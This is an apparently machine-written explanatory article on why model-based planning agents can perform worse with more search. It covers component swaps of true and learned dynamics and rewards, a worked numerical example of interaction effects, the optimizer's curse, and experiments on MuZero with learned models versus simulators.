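# Swapping true and learned dynamics or rewards to explain why planning agents fail with more search

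## How planning agents work and why more search can make them do worse

A planning agent is a computer program that predicts the results of many courses of action and takes the one with the best predicted result. Chess programs and some robot controllers work this way. Many recent agents use one machine-learning model to predict what will happen and another to score how good that would be.

More search time often improves such an agent, but Tian, Wen and Li (2026) report a clear exception in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*. They ran a standard planner on DINO-WM, a published model that predicts what a camera will see (in the compressed code of an image-recognition network). In their task, called Wall, the agent has to get from one room to another through a door. The planner solved 56% of the 148 test problems after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30 rounds, and 28% after 60. Yet over the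 first 30 rounds, it estimated that its plans would come closer and closer to the goal.

The agent may fail because its learned dynamics model is wrong about how the world works or because its learned reward model is wrong about what to aim for, and the success rate alone is not enough to identify the cause.

### The parts of a planning agent

The *state*, s, is the situation at one moment, such as the position of every piece on a board or the angles of a robot's joints. An *action*, a, is what the agent does next. The *dynamics*, T(s, a), are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. When chance is involved, T gives a probability distribution over next states. The *reward*, R(s, a), is the score for taking action a in state s. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the textbook definitions.

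The dynamics and the reward each have a true and a learned version. The true dynamics are those of the real environment, or of the simulator that stands in for it. The learned dynamics are the predictions of a trained network, usually called a *world model*. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the world model, which predicts the next state, from the agent, which selects the action. The true reward is the score people ultimately use to judge the agent, and the learned reward is a trained model's estimate of that score.

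Some agents have no reward in this sense. The user supplies an image of the desired outcome, and instead of maximising reward, the planner minimises a *goal cost*, which measures how far the predicted outcome is from that image. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) uses the squared distance between the list of numbers encoding the predicted final state and the list encoding the goal image.

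Rewards arrive over time, so a planner adds them up. The sum is the *return*. It usually includes a discount factor γ, slightly below one, that makes later rewards count for less (at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that is 15 steps away counts as 0.86). No planner can look ahead forever, and two further learned parts help with this. A *value function*, V(s), estimates all the reward still to come from a state, so that the planner can stop predicting there. A *policy prior* is a learned guess at which actions are good, and it steers the search towards them. For a plan of three actions, the planner's score is

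R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + γ³V(s₃),

where s₁ = T(s₀, a₀), s₂ = T(s₁, a₁) and so on. An error in T, R or V changes the total. Evers (2026), in *EfficientTDMPC*, a thesis on robot control, makes the consequence explicit: the planner maximises a learned estimate of the return and not the return itself, so it can exploit errors in any of the three.

### Two ways of searching

The Wall result came from a planner called the *cross-entropy method*, which suits problems where actions are continuous quantities, such as the force on a joint. The planner starts with a bell-shaped probability distribution over whole sequences of actions and draws a batch of sequences from it. It runs each sequence through the dynamics and scores the outcome. It keeps the best few, known as the elites, and shifts and narrows the distribution to match their mean and spread. It then draws the next batch from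 the adjusted distribution and repeats the process. The mean of the last distribution is the plan. Maes and colleagues draw 300 sequences per round, keep 30 and run up to 30 rounds.

The planner thus uses the scores both to select plans and to decide where to search next. Cai, Stolzenburg and Obst (2026), in *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM*, isolated the second use. They chose the elites with the real environment in the first round and with the world model in every later round. The final plan did better in the real environment in all 12 of their test cases, which covered two simulated walking and running bodies. An early ranking mistake therefore sends the rest of the search to the wrong place.

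Most agents execute only the first part of a plan, then observe the new state and plan again, a practice known as model predictive control. This lets them recover from many planning errors. With the replanning procedure published with DINO-WM, which also stops each search after 10 rounds, the same planner solved 88% of the Wall problems. The decline from 56% to 28% was measured with a single search whose plan the agent executed in full.

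*Monte Carlo tree search* suits problems with separate choices, such as the moves of a board game. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) describes the version in MuZero, a game-playing system that learns its own dynamics. The search grows a tree with the present state at its root. Each simulation starts at the root and follows branches down until it reaches an untried move. The search adds the resulting state to the tree, along with its predicted reward, its value and the policy prior's probabilities for the next move. It then passes the new estimate back up the path and updates the average return of every move along it. After the last simulation, the agent chooses its move according to how often the simulations took each one.

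At every branch the search has to weigh moves that have done well against moves it has hardly tried. One common rule takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the move's average return so far, P is the probability the policy prior gives it, N is the number of visits to the state, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. The second term shrinks as a move gets more visits, so the prior matters most at the start and the average return matters more later.

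### Search budget and search depth

"More search" can mean a larger *search budget* or a greater *search depth*. The budget is the number of candidate plans or simulations the planner may evaluate before it acts, and the depth is the number of steps ahead each one runs. In the cross-entropy method the two are set independently, so 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds make a budget of 9,000, whatever the length of the sequences. In tree search they are linked, because extra simulations tend to deepen the tree unless the experimenter caps its depth. Hamrick and colleagues therefore vary them separately. Their standard budgets range from 10 simulations in a small maze game to 150 in Go on a 9×9 board.

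Each predicted state is the input to the next prediction, so small errors build up along the plan, and Maes and colleagues warn that this can spoil long plans. Planning too few steps ahead can also make an agent fail. Evers describes an agent in a room that earns more reward the closer it stands to a target. The target is behind a wall, and the only way to reach it begins by moving away. An agent that looks one step ahead walks up to the wall and stays there, even if its dynamics and reward are both perfect. Searching deeper would help that agent, but a larger budget at the same depth would not.

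A claim that more search hurts an agent needs to specify which part of the search budget increased. When Tian and colleagues tripled the number of sequences per round on Wall, success went from 39% to 45%, a difference within the noise. Doubling the number of rounds brought it down to 28%.

### Why maximising a score selects for its errors

Suppose a planner scores three plans that are all truly worth zero, and each score carries an independent random error with a standard deviation of one. Each score is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. This example comes from the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler, and the online entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces it. In *The optimizer's curse* (2006), they showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect its true value to fall short of that estimate, even when the estimates are unbiased.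 The gap widens with the number of options. The highest of 10 such scores averages 1.54, compared with about 2.5 for 100 scores and 3.2 for 1,000.

A plan can disappoint without doing harm, as in that example, where every plan was worth the same. A larger search can still improve results even when the errors are substantial. If true quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, then on average half of the winner's apparent advantage is real, and that half grows with the number of candidates. Results get worse only if errors affect the very top of the ranking more than true quality does.

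Rare, large scoring errors on bad plans are enough to make a planner do worse with more search. Suppose ordinary plans are worth up to 0.3 and are scored correctly, but one plan in 400 is worthless and gets a score of 1. The chance that N random candidates include at least one of these worthless plans is 1 − (1 − 1/400)^N, which is about 2.5% for 10 candidates, 22% for 100 and 92% for 1,000. The planner picks such a plan whenever one is among the candidates, so it usually gets a plan with some value when it searches 10 candidates but almost always gets a worthless one when it searches 1,000.

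Repeated rounds of sampling can make plans worse through a second mechanism. The cross-entropy method draws later candidates from around the best ones from earlier rounds, so the candidates become more alike in true quality and error accounts for more of the remaining differences in their scores. Tian and colleagues measured this by executing 50 candidates from a given round. At round 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By round 20 only 44% did, and the planner was choosing mostly on error.

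A planner can exploit a model's error only if the error stays in the same place from round to round, because otherwise the planner has nothing to move towards. Song and Lee (2026), in *Planners Exploit Deterministic Error*, found this when they ran world models at reduced numerical precision. They compared ordinary rounding, which produces the same error every time the same plan comes up, with randomised rounding, which used one fresh random draw per prediction step for all candidates. The randomised errors were somewhat larger, but they did less damage. In the 19 robot-arm settings where ordinary rounding did damage, it reduced success by 44.6 percentage points on average, compared with 4.0 for randomised rounding. With ordinary rounding, the damage also grew with the number of candidates in three of the four tasks where they varied that number, as the optimizer's curse would predict.

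This *exploitation of errors* is common but not universal. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan in the same search had solved. In the other six, this failure rate was 8% or less.

### Wrong about the world or wrong about the aim

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, isolates an error in the dynamics. A cart on a track can collect a small reward on the left or a large one on the right, but a wall blocks the way to the large one. The world model is exact except that it lacks the wall. The planner therefore plans to coast through to the large reward, and the cart ends up pinned against the wall in every episode. Given the true dynamics, the same planner goes left. The planner's objective is correct, since the reward on the right really is larger.

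The same experiment shows that a model error does harm only if the search reaches it. When Aguilar Martín drew every action in a candidate plan independently, the pushes to left and right largely cancelled out and no imagined cart got as far as the wall, so the models with and without the wall ranked all candidates identically. With longer pushes in one direction, the search could reach the wall and therefore the error.

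*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) examines an agent that fails because of an error in the score. The agent plans with exact predictions and a goal cost based on the distance between encoded images. In 16 test cases, it stops short of the goal. From each stopping point, a step straight towards the goal raises the cost, and the cost falls below its level at the stopping point only right beside the goal. The stopping point therefore gets a better score than places that are closer to the goal.

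The two faults need different fixes. Tian and colleagues traced the Wall failure to the training data, in which the agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The world model therefore underestimated how far an action would move the agent, so the search chose actions that were too large. Training the model further on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%.

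A more accurate world model would not have helped the agent that stopped short, because its predictions were already exact. With the learned, less accurate predictor, the agent solved 11 of those 16 cases. Accurate dynamics make an agent better at reaching whatever its score ranks highest, even if the score ranks the wrong thing highest. People who blame such a failure on poor prediction and improve the world model may therefore get an agent that pursues the wrong aim more effectively.

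Planning can fail for reasons other than poor prediction, although prediction is usually suspected. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a planner that reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away, and finds that neither the predictor nor its training was to blame. The search can also be too weak. In *IMWM* (2026), using exact dynamics changed the success rate on a two-room navigation task from 87.7% to 85.5%, and the paper attributes the remaining failures to the limited search. A component swap tests such diagnoses by replacing the learned dynamics, the learned reward or both with the true ones and running the same search again.

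## The four combinations of true and learned parts, worked through with numbers

In one scene in *When More Planning Hurts* (2026), the agent completed the task after its planner refined the plan 4 times and reached a predicted cost of 19.7. With 8 or 12 refinements, the predicted cost fell to 10.3 and the agent failed. The paper lists several possible causes, including inaccurate dynamics, a poor measure of distance to the goal, and a planning horizon that does not suit the task.

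Component swaps shorten such a list. With two parts to swap there are four combinations, or cells, and the quantity to compare across them is

J(dynamics, reward, n),

the average true return that the agent earns in the real environment when its planner uses those dynamics, that reward and a search budget of n. For example, J(learned, true, 100) is the return of an agent that compares 100 candidate plans using learned dynamics and the true reward. The planner, the search depth, the value function, the policy prior and the test problems stay the same throughout.

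| Dynamics in the planner | Reward in the planner | What the cell isolates |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | The planner itself, with its search depth and any value function or policy prior |
| Learned | True | Errors in the dynamics |
| True | Learned | Errors in the reward |
| Learned | Learned | Nothing: this is the agent as built, with both kinds of error |

The words in brackets after J describe only what the planner uses to choose a plan. The true reward measures the result in all four cells. If the learned reward were used to measure the result, an agent that exploited that reward's errors would appear to keep improving with more search, which would hide the fault the experiment is meant to detect.

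Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) report results in *Search or Scoring?* that cover three of the four combinations. For each of 168 simulated robot-arm tasks, they took 30 short action sequences from demonstrations, ran them all in the simulator, and compared ways of choosing among them. In 95% of the tasks, at least one sequence succeeded, so a planner with true dynamics and the true reward would score 95%. Choosing by a goal cost applied to the real outcomes succeeded in 80% of the tasks. Applying the same goal cost to a world model's predictions succeeded in 50%, and choosing at random in 45%. Most of the drop from 95% to 50% therefore appears when predictions replace real outcomes. The missing combination is learned dynamics with the true success test. That test would need the object's exact position in each predicted outcome, but the model predicts image features.

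### The two effects and their interaction

Three differences summarise the four cells at a given budget:

dynamics effect = J(true, true, n) − J(learned, true, n)

reward effect = J(true, true, n) − J(true, learned, n)

interaction = J(true, true, n) − J(learned, true, n) − J(true, learned, n) + J(learned, learned, n)

Each effect is the return lost when one part is learned and the other is true. The loss when both parts are learned is the dynamics effect plus the reward effect minus the interaction. If the interaction is zero, the two losses add up. If it is positive, the losses overlap and the agent loses less than their sum. If it is negative, the agent loses more than their sum. Epidemiologists use the same four-term formula for two risk factors of a disease, and *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* calls it the interaction contrast.

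In practice, engineers usually start with an agent whose dynamics and reward are both learned, then correct one of them. Correcting the dynamics gains J(true, learned, n) − J(learned, learned, n), which equals the dynamics effect minus the interaction. Correcting the reward gains the reward effect minus the interaction. When the interaction is large and positive, correcting a serious fault can gain very little.

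### An invented example

Suppose a planner draws n plans at random and takes the one with the highest score. Most plans have true returns spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the planner scores them correctly with either true or learned parts. One plan in 1,000 exposes an error in the learned dynamics, which predict an outcome worth 2 when the plan's true return is 0. One plan in 100 exposes an error in the learned reward, which scores the plan 1.5 when its true return is 0.2. If the planner uses the true version of the faulty part, it scores such a plan correctly and passes it over.

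At n = 100 the four returns work out as follows.

- With both parts true, the planner gets the best of about 100 ordinary plans, which averages 100/101, or 0.99.
- With learned dynamics only, the chance that no candidate exposes the dynamics error is 0.999^100, or 0.905. The planner then gets about 0.99, and otherwise it gets 0. The average is 0.905 × 0.99 = 0.90.
- With learned reward only, the chance that no candidate exposes the reward error is 0.99^100, or 0.366. The average is 0.366 × 0.99 + 0.634 × 0.2 = 0.49.
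- With both learned, a plan with the dynamics error wins whenever there is one, because 2 beats 1.5. The chance of drawing neither error is 0.989^100, or 0.331, and the chance of drawing a reward error but no dynamics error is 0.905 − 0.331 = 0.574. The average is 0.331 × 0.99 + 0.574 × 0.2 = 0.44.

The same calculation at other budgets gives these true returns:

| Search budget n | Both true | Learned dynamics only | Learned reward only | Both learned |
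|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The effects follow by subtraction (from the unrounded returns, so the last digit can differ by one):

| Search budget n | Dynamics effect | Reward effect | Interaction | Gain from correcting only the dynamics | Gain from correcting only the reward |
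|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

At n = 10,000, the reward errors alone lower the return by 0.80 when the dynamics are exact. But an engineer who corrects only the reward sees no improvement, because the dynamics errors alone are enough to bring the return to zero, and may wrongly decide that the reward was fine. Correcting only the dynamics recovers just 0.20 of the lost 1.00. At high search budgets, errors in either part are enough to make the return collapse, so a small recovery after correcting one part doesn't show that the part was accurate. To show that the reward is fine, the engineer would have to run the learned reward with the true dynamics and find that the return doesn't fall.

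Which error does more damage also depends on the search budget. At n = 100, the reward error does most of the damage, and correcting it recovers 0.45 of the 0.55 lost. The dynamics error is ten times rarer, so it matters little until the search is large enough to find it. But it does more damage once found, and from about 1,600 candidates upwards it has the larger effect. Two experimenters who tested the same agent at different budgets could therefore blame different parts.

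### Credit depends on the order of the repairs

Some studies divide an agent's loss between its parts by correcting them one after the other. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a fixed set of 128 candidate plans, each executed in the simulator. The researchers compare the plan that the goal cost ranks first using the world model's predictions, the plan it ranks first using the real outcomes, and the plan that is truly best. They attribute the gap between the first two to prediction, and the remaining gap to the goal cost.

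This amounts to correcting the dynamics first and the reward second. In the invented example at n = 10,000, that order assigns 0.20 of the loss to the dynamics and 0.80 to the reward. Correcting the reward first assigns all 1.00 to the dynamics and none to the reward. Both calculations are correct, and the difference between them is the interaction. Averaging them gives 0.60 for the dynamics and 0.40 for the reward. These shares add up to the total loss, but neither equals the gain from any single repair.

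Lu and colleagues also classify individual mistakes. They count a wrong choice as a prediction failure if planning with real outcomes would have produced a nearly optimal plan, and as an objective failure otherwise. A mistake that either fault alone would have caused therefore counts as an objective failure. Prediction failures occurred in 28% to 94% of the situations they tested, depending on the model and task, and objective failures in 0% to 20%. The counting rule has little effect on their conclusion because, if anything, it understates the role of prediction.

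The size of the interaction also depends on whether the experimenter compares returns by subtraction or by division. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* makes this point about interactions in general. At n = 1,000, the interaction in the example is 0.51 by subtraction. By division there is none, because the learned dynamics cut the return to about 37% of its former level in both cases, from 1.00 to 0.37 with the true reward and from 0.20 to 0.07 with the learned reward. Subtraction suits the question here better because it measures how much return a repair would restore.

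### Why each effect needs a curve

An error makes the return fall only where the error's effect grows faster with n than the both-true return does, so a large effect at one budget does not explain a fall. Suppose the learned dynamics lower an agent's return by 0.3 at every budget. They explain why the agent does worse than the both-true agent, but its return still improves with more search because its curve rises in parallel with the both-true curve.

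In the learned-dynamics column, the return rises from 0.90 at n = 10 to 0.94 at about n = 31, then falls back to 0.90 at n = 100. It rises at first because the planner has more ordinary plans to choose from, and falls once the growing chance of finding a dynamics error outweighs that benefit. An experimenter who tested only the budgets n = 10 and n = 100 would see equal returns and miss both the peak and the start of the fall.

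The budgets also need to cover a wide range, because the optimizer's curse grows slowly. Jia and colleagues put the overestimate at about σ√(2 log N) for N fixed candidates whose true values differ little and whose errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Going from 100 to 10,000 candidates doubles log N, which increases the overestimate by a factor of only about 1.4. Doubling the budget increases it even less, so a test that does only that could easily miss the change because of noise.

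An average curve can also hide opposite trends. When Jia and colleagues used a world model to choose from growing subsets of the 30 demonstrated sequences, success rose from 47% to 63% on the tasks where the model ranked the sequences most accurately, but fell from 42% to 32% on the tasks where it ranked them least accurately. The candidates came from the same fixed set each time, so the difference came from the model's ranking, not from where the planner searched.

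In most planners, early scores steer the later search, so swapping one part changes both the candidates and the choice among them. Using a frozen set of candidates isolates the change in choice, while a full component swap repeats the search and captures both changes. Jia and colleagues also made the full search four times larger, using the learned parts throughout. In a block-pushing task with the DINO-WM model, successes rose from 62 to 70 out of 96. On the robot-arm tasks, the larger search found plans with a lower predicted cost in 108 of 112 cases, but successes with DINO-WM fell from 45 to 43.

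### When the two errors depend on each other

In the invented example the two errors sit in separate plans and neither affects the other. Real learned parts are less tidy, because the reward has to score states that the dynamics predict. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, starts from a bound that keeps them apart. For an environment without chance, and for rollouts whose actions do not depend on the state, the error in a predicted return is at most

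(reward error on real states) + M × (error in the predicted distribution of states),

where both errors are discounted sums over the steps of the rollout and M is the largest possible reward. The formula suggests that the two faults add up, but it is only an upper limit. It assumes the worst about every wrongly predicted state, and a wrong state does no harm if its reward is still about right.

Learned dynamics can also predict states that never occur in the environment, where the true reward is not well defined. In Talvitie's experiments with a simple shooting game, an agent planning with flawed dynamics did worse with the game's exact scoring rule than with a reward model trained on the flawed predictions, so J(learned, true, n) was lower than J(learned, learned, n).

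Better dynamics can also make a learned score more accurate. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* describes a learned cost, trained on real images, that estimates how many frames separate a state from the goal. Compared with its error on real images, its error was 3% larger on an accurate world model's predictions and 74% larger on a less accurate model's predictions. Exact dynamics would remove this extra error along with the prediction error, and the improvement would appear in the experiment as a gain from the dynamics alone. Researchers have measured this kind of dependence directly with LeWorldModel by pairing both exact and learned predictions with each of two goal costs.

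### What each pattern of results permits

The table below assumes the agent as built does worse as n grows, except in the row for a constant gap. "Falls" means the true return declines over the budgets tested, so each conclusion holds only for those budgets.

| Pattern as the search budget grows | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The learned-dynamics cell falls; the learned-reward and both-true cells do not | Dynamics errors are enough to cause the fall, and reward errors alone are not |
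| The learned-reward cell falls; the learned-dynamics and both-true cells do not | Reward errors are enough to cause the fall, and dynamics errors alone are not |
| Both cells with one learned part fall; the both-true cell does not | Either fault is enough, and stopping the fall requires correcting both |
| Only the both-learned cell falls | The fall needs both faults together, and correcting either one stops it |
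| All cells rise, with a constant gap below the both-true cell | The learned parts lower the return but do not make more search harmful |
| The both-true cell falls | The planner, the value function or the search depth is at fault, whatever else may be wrong |
| The both-true cell is low at every budget but does not fall | The search is too weak or too shallow for the task |
| The experimenter corrects one part and the fall disappears | That part's errors were needed for the fall; whether they are enough on their own remains open |
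| The experimenter corrects one part and the fall remains | The other learned part or the planner can produce a fall without that part's errors; the corrected part is not cleared |

Performance can drop only when both errors are present if the learned reward overrates something impossible. For example, a learned reward might give a walking robot a high score for hovering. With true dynamics, no plan makes the robot hover, so the error is harmless. With the true reward, the robot gains nothing by hovering, even if the learned dynamics wrongly predict that some plans achieve it. Only an agent with both errors will look for those plans, and a larger search makes it more likely to find them.

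Performance can fall with more search even in the both-true cell, where the planner knows exactly what each plan leads to and what it is worth. On average, this cannot happen to a planner that scores whole plans and takes the best of n random ones, but tree search can get worse because it averages returns over many continuations of a move, including ones a sensible player would never choose. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, studied invented two-player games in which every position is a win or a loss. In the harshest version, a player with a winning position has exactly one move that keeps the win. They proved that in this version tree search can make worse decisions with more search, even with the exact rules and a perfect evaluation of every position. Deeper in the tree, the proportion of winning positions below the right move approaches the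 proportion below the wrong ones, so the average returns become too similar to identify the right move.

That proof requires the constant c, which controls how much the search favours rarely tried moves, to be at least √(N³ / (2 log N)) for a budget of N positions. For N = 100 this is about 330, whereas typical values are close to 1. The theorem therefore shows that such a fall can happen, but not that it is likely in ordinary use. Nguyen and Ramanujan also found the effect experimentally in a range of the games they invented.

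The learned value function is a more ordinary possible cause. It remains after the experimenter replaces the dynamics and the immediate reward, and a larger search can still exploit its errors. A both-true cell is free of learned errors only if the experimenter also replaces the value function or runs every plan to the end of the task.

Searching too few steps ahead kept the agent in Evers's example at the wall, and it can also hold back a robot arm. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, gave a robot-arm planner the real simulator and scored plans by the true distance of the hand and the objects from a target. The planner looked five steps ahead. It succeeded in 92% of cases when the target was five steps away, but in only 41% when it was twenty steps away. The learned model reached 40% at twenty steps, so exact dynamics gained almost nothing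 there. The paper attributes the failure to the score, which measures closeness instead of progress, so a detour looks bad unless it reduces the distance within five steps. The test is close to the both-true cell but doesn't match it exactly, because plans were scored by distance while the final measure was success.

Swapping only the dynamics may not distinguish a weak search from a misleading goal cost. In *IMWM*, exact dynamics raised success on a cube-moving task from 66.2% to 76.8%. In 127 of the 139 remaining failures, the planner had no goal-reaching candidate at either of the two recorded planning steps. The researchers therefore attribute these failures to the search here too, though only for that budget and goal cost. However, the goal cost steers the search, so a misleading cost could also have led the planner away from good candidates. Running the same search with exact dynamics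 and a true measure of progress would help separate the two explanations.

Jia and colleagues use a check that needs only one known solution per task. They score that solution with the planner's learned parts and compare it with the candidates the planner tried. If the known solution scores best, the planner would have chosen it but never found it. The known solution scored best in 17 of 20 failures on the block-pushing task, but in none of the 67 failures on the robot-arm tasks, where the planner had always tried at least one candidate that scored at least as well.

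## MuZero: searching with the learned model and with the real game

MuZero is a DeepMind program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and 57 Atari video games without access to their rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presents it as a successor to AlphaZero, which plays the same three board games by searching with the actual rules. Since these games run on a computer, researchers can replace MuZero's learned model with the real game during search and leave the agent's other learned parts unchanged. Teams at DeepMind and Delft University of Technology did this and found that errors in the learned model limit what search can achieve. The DeepMind team also found that search can fail even without those errors.

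### The parts of MuZero

MuZero has three learned functions. The *encoder* turns recent observations, such as the last few screens of a video game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The *dynamics function* g takes a hidden state s and an action a, and outputs the reward r for that step together with the next hidden state s′:

(r, s′) = g(s, a).

The *prediction function* f takes a hidden state and outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of all future reward:

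(p, v) = f(s).

These two outputs are the policy prior and the value function that guide the tree search.

Training uses short stretches of recorded play. The program encodes the first observation of each stretch and then applies the dynamics function five times, using the actions the agent took. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the reward the agent received, the predicted value with the return that followed, and the predicted action probabilities with how often the search had tried each action. It then adjusts all three functions together to reduce the total error.

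No term in that total compares the hidden state with the real state of the game. A hidden state doesn't have to record where the pieces are, as long as it leads to the right rewards, values and probabilities. MuZero's dynamics and reward are hard to swap separately, both for this reason and because one function outputs the reward and the next state together.

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to find the next position, list the legal moves, and recognise the end of the game and its result. MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root of the tree. Deeper in the tree it relies on the learned functions, so its search can include illegal moves or continue after the game is over.

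Schrittwieser and colleagues compared MuZero with AlphaZero on Go. Both had trained with 800 simulations per move, which took about 0.1 seconds. With up to 10 seconds per move, MuZero still matched AlphaZero. On the Atari games, MuZero's average score rose until about 100 simulations per move and then declined slightly. The researchers suggested that the learned model was less accurate in Atari than in Go, but they did not repeat the Atari search in the real games. The Go comparison does not isolate the effect of the learned model either, because AlphaZero has its own separately trained policy prior and value function.

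### The same agents with a learned and an exact model

In 2020, Hamrick and colleagues trained ten MuZero agents on each of seven tasks, using between 10 and 50 simulations per move. They then tested the same agents with up to 625 simulations, first with the learned model and then with the environment's simulator in its place. The policy prior and value function did not change. The simulator replaced the dynamics function entirely, supplying both the real next states and the real rewards.

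Each result is a percentage of the task's usual score. With the learned model, the median score at 625 simulations was 4.7 percentage points below that baseline. With the simulator, 25, 125 and 625 simulations raised the score by a median of only about 2 points. These changes are small, but so was the overall benefit of search at test time, which at its normal budget added 7.4 points to what the agents scored by following the policy prior alone.

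The medians hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the rank correlation between the number of simulations and the score. The correlation is 1 if the score always rises with more simulations and −1 if it always falls. An asterisk marks correlations that are statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Task | Simulations in training | Learned model | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | 50 | 0.77* | 0.82* |
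| Cheetah (running) | 50 | 0.25 | 0.76* |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 50 | 0.32 | 0.48* |
| Hero (Atari) | 50 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 50 | −0.23 | 0.97* |
| Minipacman (small maze game) | 10 | −0.39* | 0.46* |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | 25 | 0.72* | 0.95* |

Minipacman was the only task where more search clearly hurt performance with the learned model. With the simulator, more search improved performance, so the decline required errors in the learned model, at least up to 625 simulations. In Acrobot and Sokoban, more search helped with both the learned model and the simulator.

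The small median gain from the simulator does not show that the learned models were accurate, because some agents had little room to improve. The Sokoban agents, for example, already solved 96% of their puzzles. A correlation also gives only the direction of a trend, not its size, so the 0.95 for Sokoban could come from a very small rise.

Searching with the simulator helped far more in Ms. Pacman than in any other task, more than doubling the score at 625 simulations. But the comparison was unfair, because the simulator contains information that MuZero could not observe. The player can eat the ghosts for a short time before they become dangerous again, and MuZero saw only the last four frames, which do not show when that time will end. A search that uses the simulator can chase a ghost until the last safe moment, which even a perfect model of what the agent can observe could not do. Hamrick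 and colleagues therefore warn that the gain may overstate what a realistic model could achieve.

The same problem can arise wherever an agent sees only part of the state. The swap then corrects the model's errors and reveals hidden facts, and the score combines both effects. An experimenter could reduce this second effect by having each simulation randomly sample hidden facts that fit what the agent has seen.

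### Unfamiliar mazes

Hamrick and colleagues also trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 computer-generated mazes, then tested them on new mazes from the same generator and on a hand-made maze that resembles the one in Ms. Pacman. When agents searched with the learned model, scores rose very slightly up to 125 simulations, then dropped sharply. Searching with the simulator gave somewhat higher scores, and the gain was larger for agents that had trained on few mazes. But scores with the simulator still levelled off well below those of agents trained directly on the test mazes, and began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

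Replacing the learned model with the simulator delayed the decline from 125 simulations to 3,125 but did not remove it, so errors in the learned model cannot be the only reason that more search did harm. Hamrick and colleagues attribute the later decline to the value function and the policy prior, which were trained on a limited set of mazes and were less reliable in new ones.

The rule that chooses moves during the search helps explain why such errors appear late. It gives an untried move a bonus of c × P × √N, where P is the move's prior probability and N is the number of visits to the state. MuZero rescales average returns to lie between 0 and 1, and its c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with N. For a move with a prior probability of 1%, the bonus is 0.09 after 50 visits, 0.32 after 625 and 0.78 after 3,125. A small search will usually skip such a move, while a large one will probably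 try it. The agent rarely made moves like this in training, so the value function has had little training on what follows them.

The swap alone does not prove this explanation. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that in some invented games, more search can make tree search worse even with exact rules and perfect evaluations, so averaging returns could also have contributed. Repeating the test with a value function trained on the new mazes would help separate the two explanations.

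### Search without the policy prior

A further experiment points more directly to the value function. Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search with *breadth-first search*, which examines every action at one depth before going deeper. Their version ignored the policy prior and scored each action by the highest value found below it, whereas MuZero's usual search takes an average.

Performance collapsed with any amount of this search, whether it used the simulator or the learned model. In Sokoban, the agent has five possible actions, so a search of five steps tries each action once and picks the one with the highest value. The simulator predicts the outcome of each action exactly, yet the agent that searched with it did much worse than one that followed the policy prior without searching.

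The likely reason is that the value function is least accurate for moves the agent seldom makes. Breadth-first search explores those moves as much as any others and then picks the one with the highest score, so overestimating one bad move can decide the choice. This is an example of the optimizer's curse, with only five moves to choose from. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) also blame overestimated values when search harms agents in continuous control.

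This experiment shows that value errors can ruin a search with exact dynamics and rewards. It removed the prior and replaced averages with maxima at the same time, so it does not show how much of the collapse each change caused.

### How the policy prior protects against model errors

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues at Delft varied the prior separately. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without chance events, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

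They began by measuring how well the learned model predicts the return from a given sequence of actions. The prediction error is

|(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) − (r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + γ²r̂₂ + …)|,

where each r is a reward the environment gives and each r̂ is the model's prediction of it. For the agent's own behaviour, the error was close to zero over short sequences and grew with their length.

The team then examined every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two games. The model's error was larger on sequences the agent was less likely to choose, because the model learns from the agent's own play, which includes few examples of them. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training also gave poor evaluations of the policies that the same agents learned later. A search that uses such a model may find a better way of playing but not rate it as better.

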